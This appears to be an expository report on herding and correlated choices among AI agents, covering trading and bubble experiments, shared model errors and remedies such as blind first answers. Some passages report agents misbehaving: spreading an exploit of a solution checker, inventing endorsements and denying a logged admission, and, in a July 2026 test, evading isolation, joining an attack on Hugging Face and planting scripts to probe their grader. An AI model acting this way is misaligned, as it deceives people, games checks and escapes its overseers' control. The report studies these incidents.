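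In the fast-price treatment, everybody knows that there is news and that every trader has a signal. The price responds fully to each trade, so traders always do best by following their own signals. In the slow-price treatment, the market maker thinks there is only a 15% chance of news. If there is news, 95% of traders are informed. By the paper's formulas, herding is profitable as soon as the numbers of buys and sells differ by two.

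Hansen and Lee call a decision "rational" if the trader buys on a good signal and sells on a bad one. This label can mislead, because in the slow-price treatment a "rational" trader can earn less than it would have by herding.

| Decision | People, fast price | AI agents, fast price | People, slow price | AI agents, slow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed own signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
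| Followed one signal, no trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Same trade on either signal, with the crowd (herding) | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Same trade on either signal, against the crowd | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Same trade on either signal, earlier trades level | 5.2% | 0% | 3.4% | 0% |
| No trade on either signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Bought on bad signal, sold on good | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
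| Herding would have paid more | 0% | 0% | 39.5% | 36.6% |

The agents never herded, even though herding would have paid more in about 37% of the decisions they made when prices adjusted slowly. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI agents herd less than human professionals and that wider use of them could reduce price bubbles.

The gap in herding is only five or six percentage points, because the professionals seldom herded either. The larger difference is that people often declined to trade at all. The human figures are estimates, because Cipriani and Guarino's published data don't allow an exact count of how often people traded with the crowd and how often against it. Hansen and Lee therefore simulated the split, and by their estimate people took only about a tenth of the opportunities to herd profitably.

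Individual models also varied widely around the averages. In the fast-price treatment, Llama 3 followed its own signal in 98% of decisions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 71%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Nova Pro did so in only 37% and 38%, less often than people. Each model went through just four sessions per treatment, so the percentages come from few separate price histories.

### Seventy or thirty, whatever the history

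The agents' written reasons suggest that they avoided herding by mistake. In one slow-price session, the first six rounds had four buys, one sell and one decision not to trade, and the price was 62. A Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent reasoned that it should buy on a good signal, which meant a 70% chance of 100 and so a value of 70, and sell on a bad signal, which meant a 30% chance and so a value of 30.

This calculation leaves out the earlier trades. For an informed trader, each buy multiplies the odds on 100 by about 2.26 and each sell divides them by the same amount. Buys lead by three, so before the trader's own signal the odds are 2.26³, or about 11.5 to 1. A good signal multiplies them by 7/3 and a bad one by 3/7, which gives values of 96 and 83. Both are well above the price of 62, so the agent should buy on either signal. The price is lower than these values because the market maker multiplies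 the odds by only 1.17 for each buy. The agent expected to make about 32 by selling on a bad signal, but on average it would have lost about 21.

The same mistake explains why the models did so much better in one treatment than in the other. An agent that always values the asset at 70 or 30 will follow its signal whenever the price is between those two figures. A slow price nearly always stays in that range, since it passes 70 only when buys outnumber sells by six. A fast price reaches 70 after a single buy. At exactly 70, the agent sees no profit in buying on a good signal, so it doesn't trade, which accounts for many of the half-followed signals. Above 70, it sells regardless of its signal. All the agents' trades against the crowd fit this pattern. For example, when the price had fallen to 15.5, one agent bought on a bad signal because it thought the asset was worth 30, although the earlier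 trades and the signal together implied a value of about 7.

In another treatment, the price was fixed at 50, as in the textbook cascade. The agents followed their own signals in more than 99% of decisions, although herding would have paid more in 38% of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made this error even though it could reason at length before answering. Llama 3 is a partial exception to this account because it seldom worked out an expected value and mentioned earlier trades more often than the others did, but it too nearly always followed its signal.

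These agents therefore mostly failed to treat the crowd's trades as evidence, rather than weighing them and rejecting them. In the three-story study of diagnoses, verdicts and startups, models did use other people's choices, but there the prompt stated how accurate each adviser was. An agent given a list of buys and sells has to infer that each trade reflects a signal. Models also seem to take stated opinions about a stock seriously. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes an experiment called Fin-Bias in which models largely copied whatever analyst rating appeared in a report, even a fake one.

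An agent's mistake can still benefit the market. Hansen and Lee simulated 100 trades in a market where the price adjusts slowly. They found that if every agent follows its own signal, the price soon settles at the asset's true value. If every agent trades for the highest expected profit, which sometimes means herding, the price typically gets there faster. But a few herds form around wrong signals and leave the price far off, an example of Banerjee's herd externality.

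All four models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are far weaker than those of 2026. A more capable model might notice that earlier trades carry information, and it would then earn more and herd when herding is profitable. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that trading agents in general are averse to herding.

### Stating the rule and swapping the colours

Whenever the formulas favoured herding, Hansen and Lee also told the agents in the prompt that it was optimal to "follow the herd" and buy, or sell, regardless of the signal. In the slow-price treatment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 then herded in 75% of decisions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 40%, while Nova Pro still never did. Across the four models, average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency.

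The agents appear to have received some of this advice too early. Hansen and Lee report that herding was optimal in 82% of these decisions. But by their formulas, herding is optimal only when one side leads by two trades, which can't happen before the third of eight rounds, so the share could be at most 75%. The profits may also be overstated, because the formulas still treat each buy as a sign of good news, even though an agent told to buy on either signal reveals nothing by buying. The test does show that three of the four models will usually herd when told that it is profitable. A firm that tuned its agents for profit could make them herd without intending to.

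Most other changes made little difference. The agents hardly ever herded when each unit of profit was worth a million pounds, when the sessions ran for 20 rounds, or when the prompt described them as typical humans driven partly by greed and fear.

The colours of the signals mattered much more. Agents in the slow-price treatment followed their own signal in 98.5% of decisions when green meant good news and red meant bad, but in 50.8% when the colours were reversed, although the instructions stated clearly what each colour meant. With the reversed colours, Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded the wrong way every time, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much as before.

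In the reversed version, Llama 3 began to buy on both signals, which accounts for most of the herding, about 9% of all decisions. This may not be genuine herding, because Llama 3 began treating red as good but also kept treating green as good, which is enough to make it buy either way. It did so even in an opening round, when there was no crowd to follow. Buying on both signals counts as herding if most earlier trades happen to be buys. In a few cases, however, Llama 3 cited the crowd. One agent bought on a bad signal at a price of 99 because the rising price and earlier purchases suggested a higher value.

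### Bubbles in longer markets

A bubble has little time to form in eight trades. Two other studies used a longer experiment in which groups of people regularly produce bubbles. Each trader starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earns 5% interest per period, and a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability. At the end, the experimenters buy back every share for 14. Since the average dividend of 0.7 is 5% of 14, a share is worth 14 throughout, and the traders have enough information to calculate this.

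The first version of the Federal Reserve paper, Hansen and Lee (2025), separates herding, which is defined against a trader's private information, from momentum, which concerns past prices alone. Agents in bubble experiments have no private signal to ignore, so these experiments test something closer to momentum, namely whether agents buy because the price has been rising. This is still a way of following the crowd, because other agents' purchases raised the price.

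Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, ran markets of 20 copies of one model for 30 periods and compared them with 19 human markets. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, used 14 models and 20 periods. The table shows how far prices deviated from 14. The last column gives the root mean squared error, in units of price.

| Traders | Study | Mean squared error | Typical distance from 14 |
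|---|---|---|---|
| People | Henning and colleagues | 430 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Ouyang and Sui | 114 | 11 |
| GPT-4o mini | Ouyang and Sui | 106 | 10 |
| GPT-3.5 | Henning and colleagues | 26 | 5 |
| Grok-2 | Henning and colleagues | 17 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | Henning and colleagues | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Henning and colleagues | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ouyang and Sui | 0.05 | 0.2 |
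| DeepSeek V3 | Ouyang and Sui | 0.001 | 0.03 |

Henning and colleagues conclude that language models price assets much as textbook theory predicts and are a poor stand-in for people. Ouyang and Sui stress the resemblance to people, because the average price in their study rose above 14 and then fell back. The results are compatible because some models produce large bubbles and others none, which an average over 14 models hides. Even closely related models, such as Llama 3.1 and 3.3, differed. The human markets strayed further from textbook pricing than any model's in the table.

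Ouyang and Sui also asked the agents for forecasts, which show how a bubble can sustain itself. After a 10% rise in price, agents expected the next price to be about 1.2 percentage points higher than they otherwise would have, and the price ten periods later to be about six percentage points higher. They then traded on these forecasts more consistently than human investors do. When bids exceeded offers, the price tended to rise in the next period, which raised the forecasts again. During bubbles, some agents wrote that they were chasing the trend or riding the bubble. Prompts that discouraged this made the bubbles significantly smaller, and prompts that encouraged it made them larger.

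Mixing models reduced bubbles only in some cases. When half the traders ran DeepSeek V3 and half GPT-4o mini, prices stayed much closer to 14 than with GPT-4o mini alone. In some other pairings, the bubble was about as large as the one the more bubble-prone model produced by itself. Henning and colleagues also ran three markets with six models in each. One formed a noticeable bubble, although most of the models had traded close to the true value when trading only with copies of themselves.

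Agents in these markets couldn't talk to one another. *TwinMarket* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added a forum where 100 GPT-4o investors posted opinions and voted on one another's posts while trading ten stock indexes over five simulated months. Early optimism led to buying, and the resulting rise in prices strengthened the optimism until the market fell sharply. In another run, Yang and colleagues replaced some of the news with alarming rumours, which they sent to the best-connected investors. The ratio of sell orders to buy orders rose from about 0.5 to 1.0, and prices fell.

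Some of this herding was built into the simulation. Yang and colleagues gave each agent a profile based on real Chinese retail investors, including their biases, such as selling winners quickly and holding on to losers. The forum showed agents popular posts by investors who traded similarly. The rumours also replaced true news, so some agents may have sold because of what they read rather than because others were selling. TwinMarket is better evidence that a simulated market can reproduce human patterns than that language models show those patterns on their own.

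Newer models may agree without any of these channels. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* that the more capable two models were, the more alike they traded, even when neither saw the other. This similarity improved prices when their shared information was right and distorted them when it was wrong.

### When the payoff depends on what others do

Some financial decisions give people a reason to follow others even if the others know nothing. When investors withdraw from a fund, it may have to sell assets at a loss, and those who stay bear the cost. An investor who expects the rest to leave should leave too. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, studies how AI investors handle this problem.

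The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 must decide whether to redeem their shares or stay. Redeeming pays 1. Staying pays

2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W),

where W is the number of others who redeem and θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments. At θ = 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody else redeems, exactly 1 if 20 others do and 0.79 if all 29 do. Both outcomes are therefore stable: if everyone stays, nobody gains by leaving, and if everyone leaves, nobody gains by staying. This is true for any θ between 0.5 and 0.77. Below that range investors should always redeem, and above it they should always stay.

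The investors all ran on DeepSeek's R1 model and chose without seeing one another's choices, so they could not herd and had to guess what the others would do. Outside the middle range they all chose correctly, but within it they split, even though their prompts were identical. Some stayed because they expected the others to settle on the better outcome. Others redeemed because they expected a flight to safety, assumed that the rest were equally likely to stay or redeem, or prepared for the worst.

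The investors reasoned more consistently when each received only a noisy private reading of θ. All 30 expected the others to redeem if their readings fell below some cutoff, and redemptions closely matched the theory. In one run at θ = 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed, but this time they differed because of their readings, not their reasoning.

Anand and colleagues also tested Q-learning, a simpler algorithm that learns by trial and error, without a language model. When the fund could default, the Q-learning investors redeemed far too often, even where staying was the better choice whatever the others did. When they stayed and the fund defaulted, they received nothing and lowered their estimate of what staying was worth. They then stayed less often and had fewer chances to correct the estimate. The language-model investors calculated expected payoffs from the prompt, and the risk of default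 barely changed their choices.

In a real run, investors can often watch the withdrawals begin. Each withdrawal is a sign that the person leaving may know something, and it also weakens the fund for those who remain. The agents in Hansen and Lee's experiment mostly overlooked what others' withdrawals might reveal. The damage to the fund is easier to act on, because an agent told how many investors had already left could put that number into the payoff formula.

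## Deployed agents: copying, or the same model making the same choice

The 30 investors in the European Central Bank experiment all ran on one model, but they couldn't see one another's decisions. If agents like these managed real money, they might all read the same report, reason about it in the same way and independently decide to withdraw on the same morning. An outside observer would probably conclude that they had followed one another.

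Agents running the same model may make the same choice without copying one another. This correlated choice can do as much damage as herding and looks the same from outside. Most of the experiments described so far could distinguish the two because the researchers also recorded what agents chose without seeing their peers' choices. Companies that deploy agents seldom have such a record. The cause still matters to them, because hiding agents' choices from one another can prevent copying but doesn't stop agents from independently making the same choice.

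### Telling copying from correlated choice

An agent can only copy an earlier choice that it could see. Records of who acted when, and who could read what, can therefore rule out copying, but they can't prove that it happened. Two agents that share a model and start an hour apart may make the same choice an hour apart, and the second will look as if it copied the first.

Comparing agents that saw a peer's choice with agents that didn't gives better evidence of copying, but outside an experiment, exposure is rarely random. Agents with the same problem tend to read the same messages, and they might have acted alike anyway. This was true of Vaid's live coding teams, where a record contained a cheat only if the problem had already led a teammate to cheat.

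The most direct test is to hide peers' choices from a randomly selected group of agents. Suppose 75% of agents choose option A when they can see their peers' choices and 60% choose it when they can't. Seeing those choices then accounts for 15 percentage points. Without the comparison group, all 75% might be mistaken for herding.

Researchers can also restore a software agent to the moment before it read a peer's message and run it again without the message, which is impossible with people. Agents don't always repeat themselves, so researchers have to run both versions many times and compare how often the agent makes each choice. Ren and colleagues describe a test of financial agents in which leading models made the same decision on identical inputs 50% to 96% of the time.

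Correlated choice has a test of its own. Suppose a model leans towards one of two options in each round, equally often to either side, and each agent running it follows that lean with probability q. The correlation between two agents' choices is then

(2q − 1)²,

which is 0.64 at q = 0.9, although neither agent has seen the other. *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) applies this reasoning to the minority game, in which players gain by picking the less popular side. Its hypothesis is that agents running one leading model crowd together because they share a lean, and that giving each of them private randomness will lower the correlation.

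### Thirty agents and one branch name

Anthropic's August 2026 report on its test swarms describes agents making identical choices. In an early version of a game-building experiment, 30 agents running the same model came online at the same time, and eighteen of them each created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writers' workshop, agents received no guidance on what to write about, yet several of them, in several separate runs, titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

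Agents in separate runs couldn't have copied that title from one another. Copying is slightly harder to rule out for the branch name, but agents that start simultaneously have almost no time to see what the others are doing.

Two agents can independently give their stories that title, so the match is weaker evidence of copying than it would be between two students, who are unlikely to invent it separately. If an agent working alone has a probability *r* of producing some detail, finding that detail in two agents' work multiplies the odds of copying by at most 1/*r*. For a phrase that one agent in a thousand would produce, the factor is up to 1,000. For a phrase that 18 in 30 would produce, it is at most 1.7, which is hardly evidence. Finding *r* requires running the same model alone many times.

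Some other examples are harder to classify. When Anthropic asked a swarm to work together and each make something impressive, over half the agents built either ray tracers, which draw images by simulating light, or compilers that can compile themselves. The agents could talk to one another, so some may have got the idea from a peer. Being able to talk didn't help them much, because agents with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

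In another experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. No agent had to copy another for this to happen, because an agent whose job keeps failing has a reason to send requests more often, and those requests make everyone else's jobs more likely to fail.

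These were all experiments, and they mostly show correlated choice. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude. It also expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would, but it gives no figures for people on these tasks.

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises a 2026 experiment by Ballestero and colleagues using games in which players earned more by choosing differently from one another. People's choices became more varied, while language models' choices stayed about as similar as before. The paper itself simulates a freight market whose prices, capacities and ratings respond to what the agents do. The agents' choices were already extremely alike on the first day, and copying explains little of that similarity. Whether they stayed alike depended on the market's rules,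 not on which models took part.

By contrast, a Google DeepMind experiment that Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 472* suggests copying. A hundred agents worked on 71 open mathematics problems, and every successful submission appeared in a library that all of them could read. One agent discovered a flaw in the system that checked the solutions. The exploit then spread through the library and later through direct messages. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted it under competitive pressure, while others objected. A shared tendency to cheat would more likely have led the agents to cheat from the start than to hold back and give in later.

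### Different models, similar mistakes

Using several models to make errors less alike works less well than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will agree on most right answers however different their errors are. On one set of exam questions with three wrong options each, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another set, mostly with nine wrong options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

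Models made more similar mistakes when they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for those factors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

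The agreement expected from random picking is easy to exceed, because exam writers choose wrong options that tempt people. Human candidates who get a question wrong would also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. The exam figures therefore show that models share errors, but not that they share more errors than people do.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, does offer a human comparison. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had said. To express how much the panel's votes were worth, Kohli used the formula

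effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ],

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. On the first task φ was 0.391, so nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. However many models a panel adds, it can't exceed 1/φ, here about 2.6, if the new ones are as correlated as the old.

| Task | Vote of nine models | Best single model | Vote if errors were independent | Effective votes, models | Effective votes, people |
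|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence set, three labels | 72.0% | 71.8% | about 94% | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| Second sentence set, three labels | 77.7% | 84.2% | about 92% | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | about 96% | 2.5 | 4.0 |

On the first task, all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Item difficulty explains some of the overlap, but Kohli estimates that it accounts for at most about a third of the shortfall.

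The human figures need some care, because people also set the right answers. When all nine models depart from the human majority on an ambiguous sentence, they may share a defensible reading rather than a mistake. They did share a clear tendency to answer "contradiction" wrongly. That answer accounted for about half of the errors on the items that all nine missed, although it was right for only 16.5% of the items overall.

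*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same weakness in voting on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly.

Confidence may not reveal shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were often highly confident in the wrong answers they shared. It used only 46 difficult science questions, so the evidence is only suggestive.

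Pairing models from different families reduces the correlation between their errors without doing much about the errors they share, according to Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They had 15 open models judge the same claims and measured false agreement, the rate at which both models in a pair accept a false claim. If the models wrongly accept shares *p₁* and *p₂* of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, false agreement is

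*p₁p₂* + ρ√[*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)*p₂*(1 − *p₂*)].

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were unrelated, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. At the correlation of 0.36 that Gorbett and colleagues found within families, this rises to 9.8%, and at the 0.26 they found across families, to 8.2%. If each model's error rate is halved to 10% and the correlation stays at 0.36, the rate is 4.2%. Accuracy therefore matters more than family in this range. The measured rates differed even less, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a second method of reading the models' judgements, the difference reversed, to 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them. Both methods read the models' internal activity instead of their written answers.

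Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses shared errors where both models confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one. It caught between 30% and 78% of the errors that pairs of models shared in their written answers, depending on the models and the data.

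The models in all these studies answered alone, so they could not have copied one another. But when agents talk to each other, a shared misconception can produce the kind of wrong majority that experimenters had to script.

### Reading the same documents

Agents can also become alike by reading the same documents. Many deployed agents look up documents before they act, and those that use the same search tool will often find the same ones. In *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* (ICLR workshop, 2026), Song varied the share of retrieved documents that trading agents had in common. The agents traded cryptocurrencies on past minute-by-minute prices. They had identical market data and fixed risk limits, and they couldn't communicate.

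As the shared portion increased from none to all, the average correlation between two agents' trades rose from 0.04 to 0.41. If we apply Kohli's formula to trades, 20 agents are equivalent to about eleven independent traders when nothing is shared, and to little more than two when everything is. The agents' combined positions also swung more widely, while their average profits did not systematically improve.

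Song calls the result herding, but in the terms used here it is correlated choice, since no agent saw another's trades. The experiment changed only one shared input, the documents, so the rise in correlation must come from them. The starting correlation was low, which shows that identical prices alone produced almost no agreement. But the agents traded on historical data, so their orders could not move the market. In a live market, their orders would also affect the prices that the other agents read next.

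Two agents can mistake a shared source for two separate ones. Asterisk describes a scenario from *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents with access to real tools, in which two agents correctly rejected an attempt to manipulate them. Both had relied on the same sign of identity, but they treated their agreement as independent confirmation. Their method would have failed if an attacker had compromised that sign.

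### Beliefs and habits in the AI Village

The AI Village is the best-documented group of agents working in the open, and one of its contests comes close to a proper test of copying. *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Shoshannah Tekofsky's review of the project's first year, describes the contest, in which agents tried to win computer games (quoted in Carrigan, 2026, *Why we need a machine sociology #4*). Agents announced in the group chat which games they were beating, others switched to those games, and the switchers scored more than they would have alone. When the project repeated the contest without the chat, agents stayed with the first game they tried.

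The models didn't make the same choices in the rerun without the chat, which is good evidence of copying. In this case, the copying helped. But the rerun removed the whole chat, including tips and encouragement, so it doesn't prove that the announcements alone changed the agents' choices.

Most other episodes in the Village were never rerun, so the evidence for copying comes from details and timing. That evidence is strong for the 93-person mailing list that o3 invented, because no other agent would have come up with the list by itself and the others believed in it only after o3 had described it. However, they were trusting a claim rather than imitating a choice.

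*The Best Lack All Conviction* describes a smaller confusion between two agents. At 10:29 one morning, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that a reader had left a philosophical question on its blog. At 10:41, Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would answer the question, but it had absorbed Opus's memory as its own and wrongly said that the comment was on Sonnet's blog and that it had mentioned the comment earlier. At 10:54, Sonnet reported a "false completion" because it had found no such comment. This led Opus to conclude, wrongly, that it had imagined the comment.

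Agents also came to doubt something true during a game in which some of them were secret saboteurs. Asterisk recounts that Sonnet 4.5 accidentally admitted in the public chat that it was a saboteur, then denied having said so. Another agent produced the time-stamped log, but several agents still began to doubt the record, and the one that had first noticed the admission apologised for spreading unverified information. The denial very likely influenced them, since their doubts came after it and concerned a specific event. Some agents also had their own reason to doubt, because they had looked for the message and failed to find it.

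It is harder to say how the agents came to exaggerate in their emails to charities. They had built a tool for checking whether people qualified for benefits, and the charity Heifer International replied to their email about it with a polite, probably automated rejection. The agents recorded this in their memory files as evidence that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

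Several agents made claims of this kind. *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, an account on the Village's own blog, reports that GPT-5 followed the same pattern as the Claude models, using the Heifer story and inventing endorsements. The Heifer story had a single origin, so it must have passed between agents or through a common record. The invented endorsements need not have spread this way, since any model prone to adding persuasive detail might invent one unprompted. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful emails, so being in the group was not enough to make an agent send false claims.

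Habits are the weakest evidence of copying. Asterisk reports that once one agent said it was wrapping up for the day, others did the same. But all the agents worked to the same schedule, so they had a common reason to stop at about the same time. A simple way to find out would be to withhold the announcement from a few randomly chosen agents. If the announcement was what made the others stop, these agents would keep working.

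### A forum with millions of agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents, has far more agents, but the evidence from it is much less certain. *Agents of Chaos* reports that 2.6 million agents registered on the site in its first weeks. Early in 2026, screenshots spread of agents debating their own consciousness, drafting manifestos and founding Crustafarianism, a religion with crustacean symbols.

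A new religion on the site could have gained followers through imitation, since agents could read one another's posts. But its theme was available to all of them from the start. Many ran on OpenClaw, agent software with a lobster mascot, and the site's own name refers to moulting. Language models are also trained on a great deal of science fiction about machines that become conscious, so a forum full of them might produce such posts without any copying. Human owners could tell their agents what to write too, and observers can't easily separate those posts from the rest.

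Two million agents on a site that share software, training text and a front page may provide much less independent evidence about copying than an experiment that hides the front page from half of its two hundred agents.

### The message board at OpenAI

An incident in July 2026 left an unusually full record of how agents influenced one another. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, and roughly 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of the evaluator METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research examined the messages and the agents' written reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

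The agents joined the attack much as people join a herd. At first, about 20% of those on the message board were involved. After one agent reported a way in and another confirmed that it worked, participation rose quickly, and over 90% of the 533 agents active in that period eventually took part. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task.

Copying is only part of the explanation, given the agents' reasons for joining. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. Ninety-seven wanted information about how the test would score them, 25 had received an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers. The researchers didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. The agents shared a goal, and about 95% of them ran on the same underlying model, so they could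 all have found the opportunity attractive as soon as they heard of it. The confirmed result was also real evidence that the method worked, so they joined partly because of informational influence.

The message board clearly mattered, since it carried the discoveries that made the attack possible. But nobody can tell from these records how many agents would have joined if they had read about the method but not about the hundreds already using it.

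On 9 July one agent set up a mailbox, a place on the board where others could leave it messages, and nobody used it. About five hours later another agent set up its own. The investigators consider this a separate invention. In its reasoning, the second agent described a problem with the crowded board, noted that mailboxes were "not the existing convention" and decided to introduce one. Several hours after that, a different agent inspected an existing mailbox, wrote that it would use "this new convention" and made its own within minutes. In less than a day, agents had therefore adopted mailboxes both independently and by copying, and the two could be distinguished only by reading the agents' reasoning.

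Agents on the board also shared a false belief that an AI grader would read the record of their work to check how they had reached their answers. They had taken the idea from a published paper about the test, which many of them had read, and they passed it on to newcomers in messages. An agent that read the idea in the paper and again on the board could easily have counted one source twice.

Some shared errors did not last. When the agents' computing environments began to reset unexpectedly, an early theory was that memory had run short. Other agents reported resets with no such shortage, and the theory fell out of favour. A later prediction of when the next resets would come was wrong, and agents quickly said so. Agents could check these theories easily because they saw the resets themselves and could post what they saw. The grader was harder to observe because it ran only after an agent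 had submitted its work and stopped running. A few agents left behind scripts that reported back when the grader ran, and one of these revealed the start of the command that launched the grader.

### Shared models in finance

Financial authorities worry mainly about correlated choice, although they often discuss it together with herding. In October 2024 the International Monetary Fund warned that AI-driven trading could make markets more volatile under stress if many models responded to a shock in the same way. That November, the Financial Stability Board listed correlated trading, lending and pricing among the main risks of AI, because many firms might use the same models and data. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that firms relying on a small number of models might take similar positions and amplify a shock by acting alike.

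Rules for individual firms address only part of this. US banking regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk in April 2026, and the new version does not cover generative or agentic AI, as Ren and colleagues note in their November 2026 survey of trading agents. The European Securities and Markets Authority holds firms fully responsible for algorithms they buy from others. But even a careful firm can examine only its own agents. The survey describes simulations of lending in which every agent passed its own fairness check while the agents together disadvantaged one group. Similarity between firms' agents could go unnoticed in the same way.

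Research on trading models partly supports the concern. One study in the survey found that most models preferred technology stocks, large companies and bets against the prevailing trend. Agents with these preferences could crowd into the same shares without watching one another, although betting against the trend is nearly the opposite of herding. Another study found that models traded in distinct, stable styles, which would spread their risks more widely.

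Nobody has yet measured the combined effect in live markets. Ren and colleagues point out that suitable tools exist, including the Lakonishok–Shleifer–Vishny herding measure and the correlation between agents' positions, but no study they reviewed had applied either to live agent trading. Most of the evidence comes from simulated markets like those in the previous section, and the survey found no study that documents coordination between firms in a live market.

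Such a measurement would be a start, but it would lump together agents that copied others and agents that made the same choice without copying. To separate them, a supervisor would need to know which model placed each order and what it had read beforehand. Existing audit trails record what an agent ordered but not why.

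## Ways to reduce harmful copying and what they cost

A company can make copying less harmful even if it can't tell which of its agents are copying. The simplest change is to have each agent answer before it sees any other answers.

### Answering before looking

In the cascade model with signals that are right 70% of the time, the twelfth agent's accuracy rises from about 84.5% to 92% if the first eleven agents choose without seeing one another's choices and everyone then sees their votes. Later agents eventually reach about 95%, because a six-to-five vote is too close to start a cascade, so the next agents still act on their own signals.

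Under this arrangement, each of the first eleven agents is right 70% of the time, compared with an average of 80% if they had chosen in turn, so together they give about 1.1 fewer right answers. The next twelve agents gain enough to offset this loss. Sgroi (2002), in *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, calls such early deciders "guinea pigs" and asks when a planner should force some agents into that role. Sgroi also considers a firm that uses them to promote a product that may be worthless.

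Even a small blind group helps, and it costs very little:

| Agents that choose blind | Long-run accuracy of later agents | Right answers the blind agents lose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.5% | 0 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 90.1% | 0.3 |
| 11 | 94.9% | 1.1 |
| 21 | 98.2% | 2.5 |

Software agents can avoid most of this loss, because the same agent can answer before seeing the other votes, read them and then answer again. The system should pass on only the first answers, since the revised ones already include evidence from other agents. This still requires an extra round of answers and a wait for the slowest agent. If the agents share a model and tend to make the same mistakes, eleven votes may provide only as much information as two or three independent ones, and collecting first answers separately helps much less.

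Permanently hiding peers' choices prevents copying. In the song market of *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, agents that saw no counts of their peers' choices could not start a runaway cascade, but they also couldn't learn from one another. Hiding choices would have hurt the AI Village agents that scored more by switching to games their peers were winning.

An owner can also occasionally buy an agent better evidence. After two agents have chosen A, the third normally ignores its own signal. Suppose the owner pays for a search that gives the third agent a signal that is right 90% of the time, and everyone knows this. If that signal favours B, the chance that A is right falls from 84.5% to 38%. The third agent then chooses B, and the fourth has reason to use its own signal. Arghal and colleagues model a benevolent planner who weighs the price of such evidence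 against its benefit to all later agents. In their simulations, planners that considered all later agents improved welfare far more than planners that considered only the next agent.

### Prompts and training

Other remedies change how an agent responds to its peers. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, tested several of them on KAIROS, a benchmark that imitates a quiz contest. A model first answers each question alone. It then sees four earlier rounds, in which its peers agreed with it between 0% and 100% of the time, and the current question with answers from three to six peers. A peer may repeat the model's own answer, give a tempting wrong answer, or oppose the model in a way that is easier to handle, by giving an implausible answer if the model was right or the correct answer if it was wrong.

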